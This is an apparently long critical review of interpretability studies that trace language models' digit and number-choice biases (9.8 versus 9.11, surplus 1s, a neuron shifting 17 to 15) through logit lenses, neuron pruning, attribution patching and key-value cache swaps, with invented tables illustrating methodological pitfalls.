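*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied the mistake in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with two others. Copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from a correct run into an incorrect one fixed the answer, and copying it in the other direction produced the mistake. Sandoval presents this as an advance on Monitor, a neuron-inspection tool that the research lab Transluce released in 2024, and describes the earlier evidence as correlational.

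If the patching result is right, a constant offset cannot be the full explanation. The offset would be the same in both formats and patching would not change it, so the format must have changed the evidence. An offset could still determine the answer when the format leaves the evidence weak.

However, the result needs independent confirmation. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials for the main claims, but these repeat essentially one question at a temperature of 0, where the model should give the same answer every time. Sandoval also says that the question-and-answer format always fails, but the paper's appendix presents a prompt in that format as the one that always works. The paper is also inconsistent about the repair, which is said in one place to need all 32 attention heads in the layer and in another to need only any eight of the even-numbered ones.

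The repair hardly generalised. The model got only two of Sandoval's five pairs of numbers wrong, and the repair fixed one of them but failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. The model correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12 in both formats, although that pair has the same structure as 9.8 and 9.11. A general habit of reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and so comparing 12 with 7, would not predict this, nor would a strong offset towards 1. A special association with 9.11, a well-known date, might predict it.

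The logit lens does not settle the matter either. Sandoval found that the formats diverged at layer 25, where the token "9" became much more likely in the format that led to the correct answer. But 9.11 also begins with "9", so this token cannot show which number the model has chosen.

Sandoval attributes the mistake in comparing 9.8 with 9.11 partly to the digit-by-digit representation that Levy and Geva found, but Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions to later research. Storing each digit separately would not cause the mistake anyway, because a model can also compare the two numbers correctly digit by digit. It only has to compare 8 with 1 in the first decimal place.

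### Neurons that serve both right and wrong answers

A model needs to raise the logit of 1 whenever 1 is the right digit, and a neuron that raises it wrongly in one case may raise it correctly in others. So if switching off a neuron corrects a wrong 1, this doesn't show that the neuron is a bias neuron.

Suppose a neuron adds 2 nats to the logit of the digit 1 when 1 is correct, and 0.8 nat when any other digit is correct. The 0.8 nat it always adds is an offset, and the extra 1.2 nats it adds only when 1 is correct are evidence. The table compares two ways of correcting the neuron in two cases. In the first, the correct digit is 8, and the rest of the model favours 8 over 1 by 0.5 nat. In the second, the correct digit is 1, but the rest of the model favours 8 over 1 by 1 nat.

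| Change | Probability of the correct digit, 8 | Probability of the correct digit, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Set the neuron to 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Subtract only the constant 0.8 nat | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Setting the neuron to 0 corrects the first answer but makes the second wrong. Subtracting the constant part gets both right. A researcher who tried only zero ablation, and only on answers with a mistaken 1, would not notice that it makes other answers wrong.

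Overall accuracy can also hide the damage. On a test where the ten digits are equally common, 1 is the wrong digit nine times out of ten, so suppressing it may raise the total score even if the model becomes much worse at writing 1 when it should. Researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where 1 is correct and cases where it is not, and to check that suppressing an equally active neuron that promotes another digit helps less.

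*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* supports the same conclusion, since connections between components explained anchoring better than individual "biased" components did. Sandoval's evidence is weaker. Sandoval could not fix the 9.11 mistake by adjusting eight suspected neurons, and concluded that correct answers depended on them too. But most of the eight had nearly the same values in correct and incorrect runs, so they may not have caused the mistake.

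The objection matters most for the neurons that Shao and colleagues linked to the digit 1 and switched off. It applies differently to Huang and Liu's result, in which changing a neuron changed the model's answer from 17 to 15. Both answers were valid, so accuracy cannot show whether the neuron carried a bias or simply helped the model choose.

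## Tracing the small-digit bias to late layers and neurons

Shao and colleagues searched the models for the source of the surplus 1s, narrowing it from the last layers to the MLPs in those layers and then to a few dozen neurons. When they switched those neurons off, the models wrote fewer 1s and correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong. The group concludes that digit bias causes some of the models' errors, but the step from fewer 1s to a cause of errors is the weakest part of their argument.

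### Digit probabilities at each layer

The *logit lens* applies a model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it ended at that layer. Every layer adds to a vector of the same length, so the same matrix can be applied at any of them.

A bias is most likely to decide the answer when the model is uncertain, so Shao and colleagues looked for uncertain answers. They began by hand with one-step arithmetic, where the first wrong digit shows exactly where the model went wrong. In a problem with several steps, that point is hard to find. They then automated the search by computing the entropy of the digits' probabilities at each layer:

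H = −sum over digits of p × log2(p)

They kept the examples in which entropy was high, for instance above 3.0 at layer 26. Entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability, and log2(10), or 3.32 bits, when all ten digits are equally likely. The threshold must be in bits if the distribution covers only the ten digits, because the maximum in nats is 2.30. At 3.0 bits, the leading digit can have at most about 35 per cent of the probability, so no digit dominates. Most of the examples kept came from the formula-evaluation task.

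In these examples, small digits tended to gain probability only in the last layers, while large digits emerged earlier and more gradually. The group also tracked the digits 1, 3 and 6 from layers 17, 22 and 25, where the three had equal probabilities. The digit 1 gained probability faster than the other two.

Starting from equal probabilities avoids the problem with the probability gaps that Datta and colleagues tracked, because tokens with equal probabilities also have equal logits. If 1 then becomes more probable than 3 and 6, its logit must have risen relative to theirs, at least as the lens measures it.

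The comparison still depends on which digit was correct. The benchmark balances its correct answers across digits, but the uncertain examples are only a subset, and 1 may have been correct in many of them. If so, its rise in the late layers could just be the model finishing a correct calculation. Tracking 1 only in examples where it is wrong would rule out this explanation.

A small-digit bias that acts late could explain why large digits rise early. Suppose the last layers always add 0.8 nat to the logit of 1. The model can then write 8 only if 8 was already more than 0.8 nat ahead, so 8 must have emerged earlier, whereas it can write 1 even if the two digits were level. Examples sorted by the digit the model finally wrote would therefore show 8 rising early and 1 rising late, as Shao and colleagues found. But the same pattern would appear if the last layers had no bias and the logit lens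 underestimated the logit of 1 by 0.8 nat in every earlier layer.

### Where the logit lens misleads

Training fits the output matrix only to the final vector, and earlier layers may store information in directions the matrix does not decode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens's output as highly informative in the last third of a network but often unintelligible in early layers, where the residual stream may instead hold low-level positional information.

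Belrose and colleagues examined the problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In a model that reads numbers digit by digit, that fault would be easy to mistake for a digit preference, because after "16" the lens might report a 6. Shao and colleagues used newer models, so this is a known risk for their results but has not been shown to affect them.

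The *tuned lens* gives every layer its own translation into tokens:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(A × h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at layer l, and A and b are a matrix and a vector specific to that layer. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

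The claim that the bias arises late may depend on the choice of lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens often ranked very common tokens first in early layers. Under the logit lens, most top predictions in those layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The paper attributes this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers. In a model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit, "1" is presumably a very common token, so a preference for it that seems to begin in the last layers under the logit lens might begin much earlier under the tuned lens.

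The tuned lens can also mislead, because it is trained to match the final output. If a layer held no information about the next token, the best translation would ignore h and use b to reproduce the model's average output. If that average overrepresented 1s, the lens would show a surplus of 1s at a layer that had none. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether training the translation had biased its early readings, and found that it did not change the results. A study of digits would need its own check, or it could avoid lenses by removing the contribution of the last few layers and counting how many surplus 1s remain.

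### Scoring a vector's preference for a digit

In many layers all ten digits have tiny probabilities, and the differences between them are mostly noise. Shao and colleagues therefore used ranks. They multiply a vector by the output matrix, sort the whole vocabulary by logit, and note the position of each digit. The *Digit Selectivity Score* of digit i is

score(i) = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i)

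Suppose the digit 1 is at rank 5 and the other nine digits are at ranks 100 to 108. The ranks sum to 941, so the digit 1 scores 941/5, or 188.2, while the digit at rank 100 scores 9.4. If all ten digits had about the same rank, each would score about 10.

The score depends as much on where the other digits are as on the digit itself, as these invented cases show.

| Rank of the digit 1 | Ranks of the other nine digits | Score for 1 |
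|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 to 14 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 100 to 108 | 188.2 |
| 5 | 20,000 to 20,008 | 36,008.2 |
| 500 | 10,000 to 10,008 | 181.1 |

The digit 1 has the same rank in the first three rows, but its score varies almost two-thousandfold. In the last row, 499 tokens rank above the digit 1, yet its score is close to its score in the second row. A high score can therefore come from a vector that promotes 1 or from a vector that mostly suppresses the other digits.

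The score also doesn't depend on the vector's length, because multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies all its logits by that number and leaves their order unchanged. The group scores a single neuron by applying the formula to z × v, the neuron's value times its direction. A negative z reverses the order of the vocabulary, but the size of z has no effect on the score. Suppose a neuron's direction raises the logit of 1 over that of 8 by 0.4 nat for each unit of z. The neuron contributes 0.004 nat at a value of 0.01 and 4 nats at a value of 10, but its score is the same in both cases. The neurons that the score identifies as pointing towards 1 may therefore include some that hardly affect what the model writes.

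### Attention and MLP outputs compared

To find whether attention or the MLPs carry the bias, Shao and colleagues computed digit scores for each layer's attention and MLP outputs and for the residual stream. They then compared the residual stream's scores with those of each output using Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order of the values. In the middle layers, the residual stream correlated fairly well with the attention output. In the later layers, it correlated much better with the MLP output and hardly at all with attention. The preference for 1 also appeared in the later layers, so they concluded that the MLPs in those layers are the main source of the bias.

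For one vector, the sum of ranks is the same for all ten digits, so it does not affect their order. Spearman's correlation within a layer therefore tests whether two vectors put the digits in a similar order. With only ten values, two unrelated orderings correlate above 0.65 or below −0.65 about once in twenty comparisons. Averaging over many examples reduces that noise but cannot establish causation.

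Some of the agreement follows from the transformer's architecture. If the residual stream is measured after the MLP adds its output, the stream already includes that output, and the two will agree more when the output makes up a larger part of the stream. Comparing the MLP output with the residual stream just before the addition would avoid this.

Even a perfect correlation could accompany a negligible effect. An MLP reads the residual stream before adding to it, so it may repeat a preference that earlier attention heads put there. Suppose 1 already leads 8 by 3 nats, and the MLP adds 0.05 nats to that lead while keeping all ten digits in the same order. The correlation is 1, but the MLP supplied less than 2 per cent of the lead.

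A layer's contribution to that lead can be calculated directly. With the final rescaling held fixed, it is

contribution to the lead of 1 over 8 = (row for 1 − row for 8) · layer output

where the rows are those of the output matrix and the dot stands for the sum of products. These contributions are in nats, and they add up across layers, so they would show how much of a wrong 1 comes from each attention and MLP output. Replacing one output at a time with its value on another question would then test the result.

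Earlier causal studies cited by Shao and colleagues also make the conclusion plausible. In those studies, MLP layers were mainly responsible for producing digits in arithmetic, while a few attention heads retrieved the operands and simple facts. But an MLP could produce every digit, right or wrong, without being the source of a preference for one of them.

### Selective neurons and the training text

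Shao and colleagues next scored the direction of every MLP neuron for each digit and combined the scores into one total per digit. These totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the Olmo-Mix-1124 corpus. They interpret this as a sign that the MLPs have learned how often each digit occurs in the training text.

A correlation of 0.949 is less impressive because there are only ten digits and their frequencies fall steadily from 1 upwards. Almost any declining series will correlate well with another. Against Benford's percentages for the digits 1 to 9, a countdown from 9 to 1 correlates at 0.86, as does a series with one high value for 1 and the same lower value for the other eight digits. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/9 reaches 0.997. The reported correlation therefore shows little more than that the totals fall as the digits get larger, roughly as the frequencies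 do.

The totals are sums over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a few extreme scores may largely determine them. In the table of invented cases, one vector scores 36,008 and another 188. A median, or a count of neurons above a fixed score, would be less sensitive to such outliers.

Shao and colleagues also plot selectivity scores for the 1,000 neurons most selective for 1 and the 1,000 most selective for 7 in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In all four models, the neurons for 1 have higher scores. In an appendix that compares 1 with the other digits in the same way, they interpret the plots as a sign that more neurons specialize in frequent digits. The plots cannot show this, because they include the same number of neurons for each digit.

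That difference might come from the output matrix instead of the neurons. A token's logit is the dot product of its row in the matrix and the vector, so a token with a longer row gets more extreme logits, both high and low, and lands near the top of the vocabulary more often. If the row for "1" is longer than the row for "7", even random vectors will look more selective for "1". Replacing the neurons with a large set of random vectors would show how much of the difference remains.

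A model that writes numbers in chunks would give a much better test of the link with the corpus. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, which gives 1,110 data points instead of ten. The frequencies of these strings also don't just decline as the numbers get larger, since people write 100 and 500 far more often than 99 and 499. If neurons absorb frequencies, their scores should follow these jumps. OLMo 2 7B would suit this test because it writes numbers in chunks and was trained on the corpus that the group counted, but it is missing from the neuron plots.

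### Switching off the neurons for the digit 1

In the last experiment, Shao and colleagues ranked neurons by their score for 1 and *pruned* the top 0.01 per cent, which removes those neurons' contributions to the residual stream. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in all, so 0.01 per cent is about 35 neurons. Because a neuron may have other uses, the group pruned only when the model was writing a digit, and restricted the pruned model's output to digits at those points.

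They tested the same four models on the four multi-step tasks, and the share of 1s fell in all sixteen cases. The table gives the results for two models. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the two before it, since the change in accuracy is the share of questions that pruning corrected minus the share it made wrong.

| Model and task | Share of 1 among digits, before → after (%) | Newly correct (% of questions) | Change in accuracy (points) | Newly wrong (% of questions) |
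|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, evaluate a formula | 16.5 → 14.9 | 3.49 | +1.22 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, linear equation | 15.9 → 14.1 | 5.05 | +0.68 | 4.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, nearest integer root | 16.3 → 13.5 | 4.96 | −0.80 | 5.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, next term | 14.1 → 12.4 | 4.73 | +1.34 | 3.39 |
| Mistral 7B, evaluate a formula | 15.6 → 11.5 | 1.22 | +0.16 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B, linear equation | 14.5 → 10.9 | 1.94 | +0.19 | 1.75 |
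| Mistral 7B, nearest integer root | 21.6 → 10.7 | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, next term | 11.9 → 10.7 | 0.54 | −1.42 | 1.96 |

When Qwen2.5 evaluated formulas, pruning broke about two correct answers for every three wrong ones it fixed. On roots, it broke more answers than it fixed. Across all sixteen cases, weighted equally, pruning broke about 92 correct answers for every 100 wrong ones it fixed.

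On roots, pruning halved Mistral's share of 1s and brought it close to the expected 10 per cent, yet the model still got more than 99 per cent of the questions wrong. The surplus of 1s was therefore not the main cause of its errors. On the same task, pruning cut Llama 2's share of 1s from 11.9 per cent to 6.6 per cent, replacing a small excess with a larger shortage.

Shao and colleagues base their causal claim on the answers that pruning corrected. They inspected these answers and found that most had originally contained a wrong small digit, and they consider it unlikely that so many corrections in such complex problems were coincidental. They were not trying to raise accuracy, and they describe pruning as a coarse tool that may damage correct answers.

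Yet an intervention that makes 1 less likely will mostly correct answers that contain a wrong 1, whatever caused the error. In one of the printed corrections, a model asked to solve 0 = −90w − 12 − 708 simplified the right-hand side to −102w − 720. After pruning, it wrote −90w − 720, which is correct. Since −102 is −90 − 12, the model seems to have added a constant to the coefficient of w, an algebra mistake whose result happens to begin with 1. Pruning made that result less likely and so led the model to the correct expression, though a bias towards 1 probably had little to do with the error.

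In another printed example, described earlier, the original model wrote 161 instead of 16, and the pruned model correctly wrote 16. The two solutions already differ in their first step, which the original model labels "1." and the pruned model labels "Step 1:". This is hard to reconcile with a rule that the pruned model may write only a digit where the original wrote one. The solutions also diverged long before the division, so the correct 16 may be due more to the different wording than to any effect of pruning on the final 1.

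Other examples fit the bias explanation better. One model wrote 5240 correctly in one line and copied it as 5241 in the next. Another copied 1664 as 1164. A mistake in algebra would not explain either error, and pruning removed the stray 1 from both. But like the copying errors described earlier, these examples were selected, so they cannot show that such errors favour 1.

### Small effects and inconsistent tables

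Pruning more of these neurons did not consistently fix more errors, as would be expected if they caused the errors. Shao and colleagues also pruned half as many, the top 0.005 per cent, or about 18 neurons in Llama 2. This smaller cut fixed more answers than the larger one in eight of the sixteen cases and fewer in the other eight. On roots, for example, it made 6.90 per cent of Qwen2.5's answers newly correct, compared with 4.96 per cent for the larger cut. The larger cut did reduce the share of 1s further on every task in Llama 2 and Mistral and on three of the four in Qwen2.5. In Gemma 2, it left slightly more 1s than the smaller cut on every task.

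This is roughly what would happen if many answers depended on near-ties between tokens. Any small disturbance would then flip some of them, in both directions, and in a long solution one changed digit can alter everything after it. The share of 1s would still fall steadily as more neurons that promote 1 are removed.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The June 2025 version of the paper gives two sets of accuracy figures for the 0.01 per cent cut, one in the main text and one in the appendix, and they differ in 14 of 16 cases. In four cases, one set shows a gain and the other a loss. For Gemma 2 on formulas, the main text reports a loss of 0.40 points and the appendix a gain of 0.46. The models always wrote their most likely token, so repeated runs should have given nearly identical results. The average gain over the 16 cases is 0.16 points in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix,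 which would mean that pruning broke almost as many answers as it fixed. Shao and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025 for the NeurIPS conference, and the final tables may differ.

A small effect doesn't prove that the neurons are unimportant, because models can compensate for damage. The LessWrong post *do tabular foundation models repair themselves* describes this as *self-repair*, in which other components change their behaviour after an ablation and the output barely changes. Researchers have observed self-repair in language models, and it would make pruning understate what the neurons normally do. When the pruned neurons are in the last layers, the model can compensate only a little, since only the layers after them can respond.

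### Controls for the pruning experiment

Removing neurons that promote 1 should lower the number of 1s in any model, even one with no bias. The fall in the share of 1s therefore confirms that the score found neurons that promote the digit, but it does not show that they produce the surplus. The paper reports no comparison with other neurons, and a few more runs on the same benchmark would make the result much easier to interpret.

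| Additional run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Prune equally many random neurons in the same layers, with similar activity | Whether any disturbance fixes and breaks as many answers |
| Prune the neurons most selective for 7, then those for each other digit | Whether neurons for 1 affect errors more than neurons for other digits do |
| Leave the neurons alone and subtract a constant from the logit of 1 | Whether the neurons matter beyond making 1 less likely |
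| Rank neurons by their measured effect on wrong 1s | Whether the score picked the right neurons |

In the run with a constant, researchers would set the constant to lower the share of 1s by as much as pruning does. If the constant fixed as many answers as pruning and broke fewer, a fixed push towards 1 would explain the surplus of 1s better than a fault in particular neurons. In every run, researchers would need to measure accuracy separately for cases where 1 was the correct digit and cases where it was not, for the reasons given in the discussion of neurons that contribute to both right and wrong answers.

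Measuring a component's effect directly matters because importance scores can be badly wrong. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (2026) compared a common score, gradient size during training, with the effect of removing attention heads and MLP layers from transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. Removing components with large gradients sometimes improved the model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, while removing some with small gradients destroyed it. The Digit Selectivity Score does not use gradients, but it ignores how strongly a neuron is active, so there is little reason to expect it to match the size of the neuron's effect.

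### Neurons that carry the digits of an answer

Other experiments from 2025 change digit neurons to control a model's answer, rather than only to make it less accurate. They show how closely these neurons are involved in ordinary arithmetic.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looks for separate sets of neurons behind the hundreds, tens and units of a result. It identifies them with 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions, each preceded by one solved example such as "157 + 431 = 588". To test a set, it runs the model on a base question and a source question, then copies the values of those neurons from the source run into the base run. In the paper's illustration, the base result begins with 57 and the source result ends in 3. Copying the values of the units neurons makes the model write 573.

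In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) steer a model's answers to additions towards chosen digits. They train a linear classifier to recognize simple arithmetic patterns from the values of neurons that respond to them, and it is more than 90 per cent accurate. The classifier's weights also show which neurons matter most for each pattern. By changing only the top 50, they set the units digit of the answer as intended more than 80 per cent of the time, and the tens digit nearly 70 per cent of the time.

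If a few dozen neurons can determine a digit, some of the roughly 35 neurons that Shao and colleagues pruned in Llama 2 may produce a 1 when 1 is correct. That would explain why pruning broke nearly as many answers as it fixed. However, the two studies do not measure whether models produce any digit too often, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim that certain neurons cause such a bias.

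Copying values between questions, as in *Modular Arithmetic*, could test that claim directly. Researchers would replace the values of the neurons most selective for 1 with their values on a question that has a different correct digit. If the neurons carry part of the calculation, the answer should move towards that question's correct digit. If they add a constant push towards 1, copying their values will change almost nothing, even though switching them off makes 1 less common. Neurons of this second kind would be much better candidates for the source of the surplus than neurons chosen by their score alone.

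## Following one choice between 17 and 15 by intervention

The pruning experiments on arithmetic removed a few dozen neurons at once and counted the digits in the answers. Huang and Liu instead changed a single neuron and traced the effect to one final number. Every whole number from 1 to 30 was a valid answer to their main prompts, so an edit could change the model's choice without making the answer wrong.

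### Nominating neurons

Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 MLP neurons. Patching tests one neuron per run of the model, so researchers usually estimate every neuron's effect first and test only the most promising ones. Huang and Liu used two kinds of estimate. Both compare a request for a number from 1 to 30 with a *donor* prompt, which is the same request with an upper limit of 20, 35, 40 or 50. They start from the change in each neuron's value between the two prompts, measured just before the answer.

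*Perturbation probing*, which Liu, Li and Wu introduced in *Perturbation Probing* (2026), multiplies this change by the neuron's direct push on the output:

score = (push towards one token over another, per unit of the neuron's value) × (change in value)

Huang and Liu compared two first digits, such as the 1 of 17 and the 2 of a donor answer like 23. They scored each neuron by multiplying how much its direction favours one digit over the other by how much its value differs between the two prompts. If the direction favours 1 over 2 by 0.05 nat per unit and the value differs by 6, the score is 0.3 nat. The first factor comes from the model's parameters and the second from one run of each prompt, so two runs are enough to score every neuron. However, the score covers only what a neuron adds directly to the final vector, not its effects through later layers.

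*Gradient attribution* includes those later layers. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an internal value changes very slightly:

score = (rate at which the lead of 17 over the donor's number changes with the neuron's value) × (change in value)

This approximation of patching is called *attribution patching*. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), it scores every component on a pair of prompts using two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Patching each component separately can be impractically slow. For example, Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

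The estimate is exact only if the rate stays constant over the whole change. Suppose raising a neuron's value by x changes the output by 0.1x − 0.01x² nats. At x = 8, the gradient predicts a change of 0.8 nat, but the real change is 0.16. Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the component itself. In fourteen tests on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the average error for the five most important components was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of the true effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects that patching measured.

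A high score is therefore a reason to test a neuron, not evidence that it matters. Testing removes neurons that the estimate overrated, but it can't recover those left off the list. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways attribution patching can miss important components. The gradient may be close to zero at the starting value, or a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating either one hides the total effect.

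Huang and Liu ranked neurons in the last quarter of the layers, combined the top twenty from each ranking method, and cut the list to twenty. They then patched these neurons and set them to 0. They kept only neurons whose removal left the model's usual answers unchanged for the ranges 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. From these they chose the neuron whose removal most increased the probability of 17 in the range 1 to 40.

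The winning neuron was 8172 in layer 29. It ranked first by gradient attribution but only 31st by perturbation probing, which would not have been enough to select it. Detailed measurements on two prompts for the range 1 to 40 suggest why. Setting the neuron to 0 changed the answer from 23 to 17. Only about 7 per cent of the first digit's shift from 2 towards 1 came from the neuron's own direction, while about 87 per cent came from the reaction of the MLPs in layers 32 to 35. Perturbation probing misses that reaction, as does the Digit Selectivity Score of Shao and colleagues.

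Huang and Liu also found a suitable neuron in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a variant of the same model, and in Qwen3-8B. No single neuron met their criterion in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B, the two largest models in the search, but five models are too few to show that size was the reason. The choice may depend on many neurons together in those two models, or the search may have missed the right one.

### Setting the neuron to zero

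The neuron had been selected partly using the range 1 to 40, so a rise in 17s there was expected. To test whether the effect would carry over to new wordings, Huang and Liu wrote 20 paraphrases of the request, of which 16 to 20 were usable depending on the model, and sampled 32 replies to each.

| Model | Share of 17, neuron unchanged | Share of 17, neuron set to 0 | 95% interval for the increase |
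|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.66 to 0.92 |

The decoder settings may exaggerate the change in the underlying probabilities. Huang and Liu used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which both favour the more probable number.

As a control, Huang and Liu set 100 random neurons in each model to 0, one at a time. The largest increase in the probability of 17 was 0.003. The random neurons had directions of the same length as the selected neuron's, but Huang and Liu did not match the neurons' values. Setting a neuron to 0 changes almost nothing if its value is already near 0. The control therefore shows that setting an arbitrary neuron to 0 does not have this effect, but it does not rule out that removing another contribution of the same size would.

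The effect of neuron 8172 on the choice between 17 and 15 depends on the range. In the range 1 to 40, setting the neuron to 0 raised 17 relative to 15 on all twelve prompts that Huang and Liu compared, by a median of 1.46 nats. In the range 1 to 30, it lowered 17 relative to 15 on all twelve, by a median of 1.47 nats. These opposite effects show that the neuron does not add a constant offset between the two numbers. Its direct effect on the first digit hardly varied across seven ranges, but later layers turned it into different changes in the output. Huang and Liu removed between 60 and 85 per cent of the difference between ranges, depending on the model, by holding the later MLP outputs fixed.

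Removing the neuron did not make the choice fairer either. On a separate set of prompts, the average divergence from a uniform distribution went from 2.31 to 2.30 nats in Qwen3-4B and stayed at 1.62 in Qwen3-8B. The divergence changed more on individual prompts, but it fell on some and rose on others.

The edit also affected some arithmetic. Huang and Liu scored 571 problems with answers between 1 and 30. In Qwen3-4B, setting the neuron to 0 changed the probability of the correct answer by 0.007 on average, but by 0.62 on one problem. Many of the sensitive problems were equations with two nearly tied answers, and control neurons had similar effects on them. None of the three models passed every check Huang and Liu set in advance. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, the edit changed the usual answer for the range 1 to 20 from 13 to 5.

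### A smaller edit that changes the second digit

For their most detailed experiment, Huang and Liu made a much smaller change, adding 1.82 to the neuron's value. This is a quarter of the typical difference between prompts with an upper limit of 30 and prompts with a limit of 35, so the edit is well within the neuron's natural variation.

In Qwen3-4B, the neuron 8172 edit lowered the odds of 17 relative to 15 on all eighteen prompts for the range 1 to 30, by an average of 0.28 nat. An equally large contribution from another neuron in layer 29 raised those odds by an average of 0.07 nat. The neuron 8172 edit changed the most likely answer on only one prompt, the near tie described at the start: "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]."

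| Number | Probability without the edit | Probability with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 |

In the last row, the edit makes 17 less likely overall because 15 gains probability, even though the log-odds of 17 against 23 rise by 0.40 nat. Comparing only 17 with 23, which was never a likely choice, would misleadingly suggest that the edit makes 17 more likely.

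Huang and Liu also varied the size of the edit. The probabilities changed gradually, but the answer switched from 17 to 15 somewhere between 87.5 and 100 per cent of the full size. Editing the control neuron left the answer at 17 at every size they tested.

Both answers begin with 1, and the model writes that 1 with or without the edit. Huang and Liu made the edit only at the last position before the answer and switched it off before the model processed the 1. After the 1, the model favours 7 over 5 by 0.390 nat in the unedited run and 5 over 7 by 0.030 nat in the edited run. Both runs have the same text at this point and the neuron is no longer edited, so something from the earlier step must carry the influence forward.

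### The key-value cache

Attention heads carry it. When a model processes a token, each head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. (This value is a vector, unlike a neuron's value, which is one number.) The current query and the stored keys set the weight of each position, and the head adds up the values using those weights:

weight of position j = exp(query · key j / constant) / sum of the same expression over all positions

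head output = sum over positions of (weight × value)

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when the model adds a new token, so the program stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. When Qwen3-4B processes the 1, its heads read the stored keys and values for the whole prompt, including those for the position Huang and Liu edited.

In each layer, attention comes before the MLP, so an edit in the MLP of layer 29 can change keys and values only in layers 30 to 35, and only at the edited position. The stored data confirmed this. When Huang and Liu swapped all of these entries between the edited and unedited runs, each run reproduced the other's continuation exactly. That result follows from the architecture, so it checks the experiment but does not narrow down the route by which the edit affects the continuation.

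Swapping fewer entries does narrow it down. The table shows what happened with layers 32 and 33, the pair with the largest effect.

| Run | Lead of 7 over 5 (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Unedited, with edited entries for layers 32 and 33 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |
| Edited, with unedited entries for layers 32 and 33 | +0.257 | 17 |

Each swap accounts for about 68 per cent of the total change of 0.42 nat, but only one changes the answer. The edited run is just 0.03 nat from a tie, so a small shift restores 17, whereas the unedited run must shift by 0.39 nat to reach 15. Putting unedited entries for layers 30 and 31, or for layers 34 and 35, into the edited run also restored 17, but with smaller effects. Counting restored answers would not have shown this difference between the three pairs of layers.

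In layers 32 and 33, swapping only the values produced about 54 per cent of the total change, and swapping only the keys produced about 14 per cent. The edit therefore acts mostly by changing the content that the heads take from the position, and less by changing how much weight they give it. The swaps do not fully separate these two effects, because a changed value in layer 32 also alters the queries in layer 33.

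A separate experiment shows the same dependence on stored information when the first digit also changes. In separate runs, Huang and Liu edited one neuron in layer 28 and one in layer 35, the last layer. Both edits made the model begin with 2 instead of 1, but the answer was 27 after the layer 28 edit and 24 after the layer 35 edit. An edit in the last MLP can't change any stored keys or values, so it affects only the next token. These edits were much cruder, however. The layer 28 edit added more than twice as much to the residual stream as that layer's entire MLP output.

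### Attention head 26 and the layers after it

Layer 33, which has 32 attention heads, had the larger effect of the two layers. Huang and Liu used a rough estimate to pick head 26 as a candidate, then tested it directly. They first gave the edited run the unedited values for layers 32 and 33, which changed the outputs of the heads in layer 33. They then copied only head 26's new output into an ordinary edited run.

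Copying this one head's output raised the lead of 7 over 5 from −0.030 to +0.123 nat, so the model answered 17 again. This increase of 0.153 nat was about 82 per cent of the effect of copying the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, but only 36 per cent of the change that the original edit caused. Copying the outputs of the other 31 heads together raised the lead by only 0.034 nat, but that was also enough to restore 17.

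The control for this step was weak. Huang and Liu compared head 26 with head 0, which had almost no effect, but head 0's output had changed only about 4 per cent as much as head 26's. A head whose output had changed equally would have been a better control.

The difference between head 26 and the other 31 heads arises after layer 33. The two replacements changed the residual stream by almost the same amount, and their immediate contributions to the lead of 7 were nearly equal, at 0.022 and 0.023 nat. By the end of the model, the effect of head 26 was about 4.5 times as large.

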